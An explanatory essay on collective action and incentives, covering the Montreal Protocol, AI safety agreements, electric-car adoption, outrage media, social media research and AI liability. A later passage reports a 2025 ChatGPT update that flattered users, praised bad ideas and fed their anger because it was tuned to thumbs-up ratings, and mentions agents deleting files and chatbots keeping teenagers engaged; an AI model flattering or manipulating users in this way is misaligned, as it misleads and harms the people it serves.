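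All 198 parties have joined. If each had decided independently with probability 0.9, the chance of all joining would have been about one in a billion. Governments influenced one another, and the treaty's designers had arranged for this. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven ratifications from parties together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, so no government had to make the sacrifice alone. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. Developing countries got a grace period and, from 1990, a fund to cover their extra costs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

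The ozone layer is recovering. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. At its peak, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. A single year's weather can shrink the hole, so the long trend is better evidence. Scientists projected in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Newer research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that recovery could take up to a decade longer, partly because factories leak ozone-depleting chemicals they use as raw materials.

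Carlin could reply that hardly anyone had to sacrifice much. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the substitutes, and people kept their refrigerators. The United States government expected the benefits to its own citizens to far exceed the costs, so it had a selfish reason to act. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had also made a slow danger seem sudden and frightening, although scientists had not yet confirmed its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

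Giving up fossil fuels is far harder, because almost everything people do takes energy. Still, governments have used the same treaty to make some progress on climate change. In 2016 they extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and 173 parties have ratified that change. The treaty is evidence that people can act together against a slow danger when substitutes exist and holdouts are penalized, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a large loss.

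Even this success depends on continued funding. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the treaty's secretariat could fall below its required cash reserves by 2031, and that rich and poor countries are arguing over how much the fund needs.

### AI agreements and the promise to pause

Carlin's argument suggests that part of the AI problem resembles the Kennedy case, because only a few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable AI models of their time. Their chief executives could meet around one table, as ExComm did.

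Recent events suggest that cooperation is easier when few parties are involved. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?*. About two months later, on 3 December, the White House said that six rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had all agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But a safety team and an auditor cost such companies little, so their agreement is very weak evidence of whether they would give up something valuable.

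A better test of that was Anthropic's promise to stop training or releasing more dangerous models if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety criticized that decision in November, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the incentive is the one Carlin described. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence, while the danger shrinks only a little if its rivals carry on. Kennedy, by contrast, had one opponent, who also wanted a way out, and when Kennedy held back, the bombing did not happen.

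Rivalry between states makes AI look even more like Carlin's environmental case. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. In 1987, by contrast, the United States and the European Community, which together made most of the world's CFCs, signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day. An agreement can survive without many small countries, but the Paris Call lacks the United States and China, the two that matter most.

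Some of the harm from AI may also be too gradual to alarm anyone, and there would be no single piece of evidence, such as a photograph of a missile site, to show a president. People could make many small decisions, each sensible for the person making it, and come to depend on systems that nobody fully checks.

The Montreal Protocol offers a partial precedent, but agreement on AI would be harder than it was on CFCs. A company that stops making CFCs can sell a replacement, but one that pauses its best AI models has nothing equivalent to sell. Scientists can also check reported CFC emissions by measuring the air, while no comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run. The protocol's rule that nobody had to act until enough others had joined may be easier to apply to AI. A developer could promise to pause once rivals with most of the world's AI computing power had made the same promise,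 and it would give up very little until they did.

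## Technology, self-interest and the speed of change

### A car people want for themselves

Carlin was pessimistic about the environment because he thought protecting it would take sacrifice, so he liked the idea of a solution that needed none. His example was Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company, which he admired more than SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Someone who buys a Tesla because it is a good car also pollutes less, even if they don't care about the climate. This is enlightened self-interest, which means pursuing one's own advantage in a way that also benefits others. It avoids the collective action problem because no buyer loses anything by going first.

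Carlin and Fridman came closest to agreeing on this subject, but Fridman concluded more broadly that one founder can do what governments cannot. Carlin's argument depends on the product, while Fridman's depends on the person behind it, and the evidence since 2020 supports Carlin's much better.

People bought about 3 million electric cars in 2020, counting plug-in hybrids. In 2025 they bought more than 20 million, a quarter of all new cars, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The agency expects that share to reach 29% in 2026, according to *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). But growth has slowed, with sales in the first ten months of 2026 only 5% higher than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026).

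Buyers do not seem to have become more willing to make sacrifices for an electric car. *Technology advancement is driving electric vehicle adoption* (2023), a study in which American car buyers chose between vehicles, concluded that better technology had raised demand more than changing tastes had. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers ran such experiments eight years apart, and buyers still wanted much the same things, such as longer range and lower running costs. In a 2025 survey of European Union citizens cited by the IEA, many would not pay more for an electric car than for a comparable petrol one.

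The same self-interest leads people to buy bigger cars. Large cars and SUVs make up almost 70% of the electric car market. Because cars last for many years, only about 5% of those on the road are electric. Electric cars saved 1.2 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, a little over 1% of world consumption.

### Subsidies, regulation and Chinese factories

Several governments have recently withdrawn support for electric cars or tightened the rules on petrol ones, which gives a rough idea of how much policy matters. The IEA reports what happened to sales:

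| Place | Change in policy | Electric car sales |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Discount removed | Down 70% in 2024 |
| Canada | Federal rebate ended in early 2025 | Down more than 30% in 2025 |
| United States | Tax credits ended after September 2025 | Down 45% in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Europe | Stricter EU carbon dioxide limits from 2025 | Up more than 30% in 2025 |

The falls in sales overstate the effect of subsidies, since some Americans hurried to buy before the credits ended. But the effect of those early purchases should be temporary, and a year later the American market had "stabilised at a lower level rather than recovered", according to AsiaOne's paraphrase of the data firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence. Many buyers in these countries wanted an electric car only at the subsidized price.

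China is the best evidence for Carlin's idea. Nearly 70% of the battery-powered cars sold there in 2025 were cheaper than their petrol equivalents before any government incentive, up from around 50% in 2021. Electric cars took almost 55% of the market. But government policy contributed to these low prices. The IEA attributes China's lead to "decades of industrial policy, innovation and scale", and puts its manufacturers' production costs about 35% below those in advanced economies.

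Tesla also needed governments. The US Department of Energy lent it $465 million in 2010, which it repaid early. In 2020, the year of the conversation, Tesla earned about $1.6 billion by selling regulatory credits to other carmakers, more than twice its profit. A $1.6 billion NASA contract rescued SpaceX in 2008, when it was nearly out of money, so neither company is a good example of a founder working without the state.

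So self-interest can sustain a change like this once the product is good and cheap, but public money did much to make it that way. Taxpayers did make a small sacrifice. Because taxes are compulsory, no one could leave the cost to everyone else. Governments often deal with collective action problems this way.

### What one founder can do

Tesla showed that an electric car could be fast and desirable, and its Model Y was still the world's best-selling battery-powered car in 2025. But Chinese companies supplied 60% of the electric cars sold that year, and North American companies about 15%, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year are set to be electric* (2026). Tesla delivered 486,532 cars from July to September 2026 (Tesla, 2026), 2.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates* (2026). Its Chinese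 rival BYD sold 490,168 vehicles in October alone, according to Vimal's *BYD October NEV sales rise 11% to extend six-month streak* (2026), although that figure includes plug-in hybrids, which Tesla doesn't make.

BYD was already selling a plug-in hybrid in 2008, four years before Tesla's first mass-produced sedan. Without Musk, the shift to electric cars would still have come, though probably later and with less glamour. That fits Carlin's doubts about the great man theory, although Fridman could fairly answer that BYD has a remarkable founder too.

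A founder can also drive customers away. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later campaigned for Donald Trump. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares new registrations in American counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before the purchase, Tesla was gaining fastest in the more Democratic counties, but afterwards that trend reversed. The paper estimates that Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more vehicles in the United States by April 2025 if not for Musk's politics.

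That estimate may be too high. It implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold at least a million cars a year in the United States, when its best year was about 671,000. Industry analysts interviewed for Axios's *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were skeptical, though Gillingham said Tesla could have built that many. Part of the reversal might have happened anyway if the most eager buyers in Democratic areas already owned Teslas. But when Gillingham and colleagues compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, they found a similar result.

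More importantly for Carlin's argument, they also found that almost every buyer who turned away from Tesla chose another electric or hybrid car, so rivals' sales rose by 17% to 22%. Much of the environmental benefit therefore remained despite the founder's unpopularity, though some of those hybrids have no plug and run entirely on petrol.

### Talk radio and the sale of "heat"

Carlin also knew from his career in talk radio how self-interest can do harm. Managers wanted what they called "heat", because angry, excited listeners stay tuned and a station can sell their attention to advertisers. In his account, division in the country was a by-product of making money and didn't require anyone to want it.

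Economists call such by-products externalities, meaning effects on people who are not part of the deal. A Tesla buyer's neighbors get cleaner air without paying for it, while a radio station makes public life more hostile for its neighbors without compensating them. The profit motive works the same way in both cases, so an appeal to self-interest is incomplete until someone checks what the by-product is.

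In *The Outrage Industry* (2014), Jeffrey Berry and Sarah Sobieraj similarly attribute the growth of angry political talk largely to deregulation, new technology and competition for loyal audiences. However, Carlin's account leaves out some of the demand for talk radio. Many conservative listeners felt that the established news media ignored them, and talk radio gave them something they valued. Some hosts and owners also had political aims.

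### A new Pearl Harbor

Some changes can't happen quickly because too few people gain from them. Carlin cited from memory a Project for the New American Century report about the need for a new Pearl Harbor. The think tank wanted the United States to remain the dominant military power.

*Rebuilding America's Defenses*, the think tank's September 2000 report, predicted that transforming the armed forces would probably take a long time, "absent some catastrophic and catalyzing event – like a new Pearl Harbor". The passage concerns how fast the Pentagon could adopt new military technology, such as missile defenses and unmanned aircraft, while still paying for its existing forces. After September 11, 2001, many people read it as a wish for an attack or even as evidence of a plot, but the text supports neither reading.

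It was only partly right as a prediction. Military spending rose steeply after the attacks, but much of the money went to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A shock can remove resistance to change without ensuring that people make the change its advocates wanted.

### Guinea pigs

New consumer technology can spread quickly without such a shock. Carlin's children were 18 and 15 in 2020, and he felt they already lived in different technological worlds. This is plausible for social media. TikTok absorbed its rival Musical.ly and became a mass product in the United States in 2018, when one child would have been about 16 and the other about 13. But technology does not speed up everywhere at once. An app can reach a whole school in a term because nobody has to scrap anything to start using it, while electric cars are still a small share of the cars on the road.

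Carlin called social media users "guinea pigs", and he left open whether the medium changes people or reveals what they were already like. There is good evidence that it reveals them. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, 2022) studied Americans and Danes and found that people who are hostile in political discussions online are mostly hostile offline too. Their hostility is more visible online because thousands of strangers can read it.

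But the medium also changes behavior. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (William Brady and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets and found that users who received more likes and shares for outrage later expressed more of it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence of cause and effect because it was an experiment, which used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. Seeing fewer hostile political posts for ten days warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more of them cooled those feelings by a similar amount.

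Leaving a platform altogether seems to matter less. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some users to stay off one of the two platforms for six weeks before the vote. This had almost no effect on political polarization.

The most likely answer to Carlin's question is that social media mostly exposes what people are already like and also changes them a little. But these experiments cannot rule out a large effect on society as a whole. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it, and there is no comparable country without social media to serve as a control group.

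### Fridman's kinder rival to Twitter

Fridman wanted to build a competitor to Twitter that would encourage people to be kinder. Carlin objected that governments would block anything that threatened them. China has indeed blocked Twitter since 2009, and Russia restricted Twitter and Facebook in March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine. But those governments feared news and organized dissent, and might not worry about a network that merely made people more polite.

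In a democracy, Fridman's bigger problem would probably be the one Carlin had described in radio. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users' own posts became less toxic, which supports Fridman's hope that kindness spreads. But they also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A kinder network funded by advertising would have to earn less from each user or attract people who had avoided other networks.

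Carlin did concede that empathy could be made fashionable, much as Teslas were, so that people would be kind partly because it made them look good. But fashion is unreliable. Gillingham and colleagues mention a bumper sticker from Tesla owners that reads, "I bought this car before I knew Elon was crazy."

### When profit rewards safety in AI

The argument about incentives can be extended to AI, though neither man did so. Safety should be profitable when a fault harms customers and they can tell who caused it. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. Speed is more likely to be profitable when the harm falls on outsiders, appears years later or is hard to trace, and when customers move to whichever company releases the best model first.

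Flattery can be the chatbot version of "heat". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT praise users' bad ideas and encourage their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The quick withdrawal suggests that embarrassment can also give companies a reason to make their products safer, at least when the fault is obvious to everyone.

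Teenagers are the next guinea pigs, to use Carlin's term. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that three years after ChatGPT appeared, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% said they had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. These figures do not show harm, and some of those teenagers may have had nobody better to ask. But a company that earns more when a lonely teenager keeps talking to its chatbot has little incentive to encourage him to see his friends.

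Governments can change such incentives by making companies pay for the damage they cause. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Suppose that delaying a model for a month costs a developer $300 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The delay prevents $500 million in expected damage, so the developer ought to wait. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, waiting saves it just $50 million, and it will release the model. If it has to pay for all the damage, waiting saves it the full $500 million, so the delay is in its own interest as well as society's. Unlike voluntary AI agreements, a law also binds a company's American competitors.

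Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage. Cutting the chance of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to society but at most $5 billion to the company, so the company would refuse many delays that would benefit society. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

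The provision may not help teenagers much either, since someone who comes to depend on a chatbot is its user and arguably not a third party. Ordinary lawsuits may help them more. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over her son's suicide. A year later the company announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It gave up some of its keenest users once keeping them became expensive, though the lawsuit may not have been the only reason, since lawmakers were also pressing the company.
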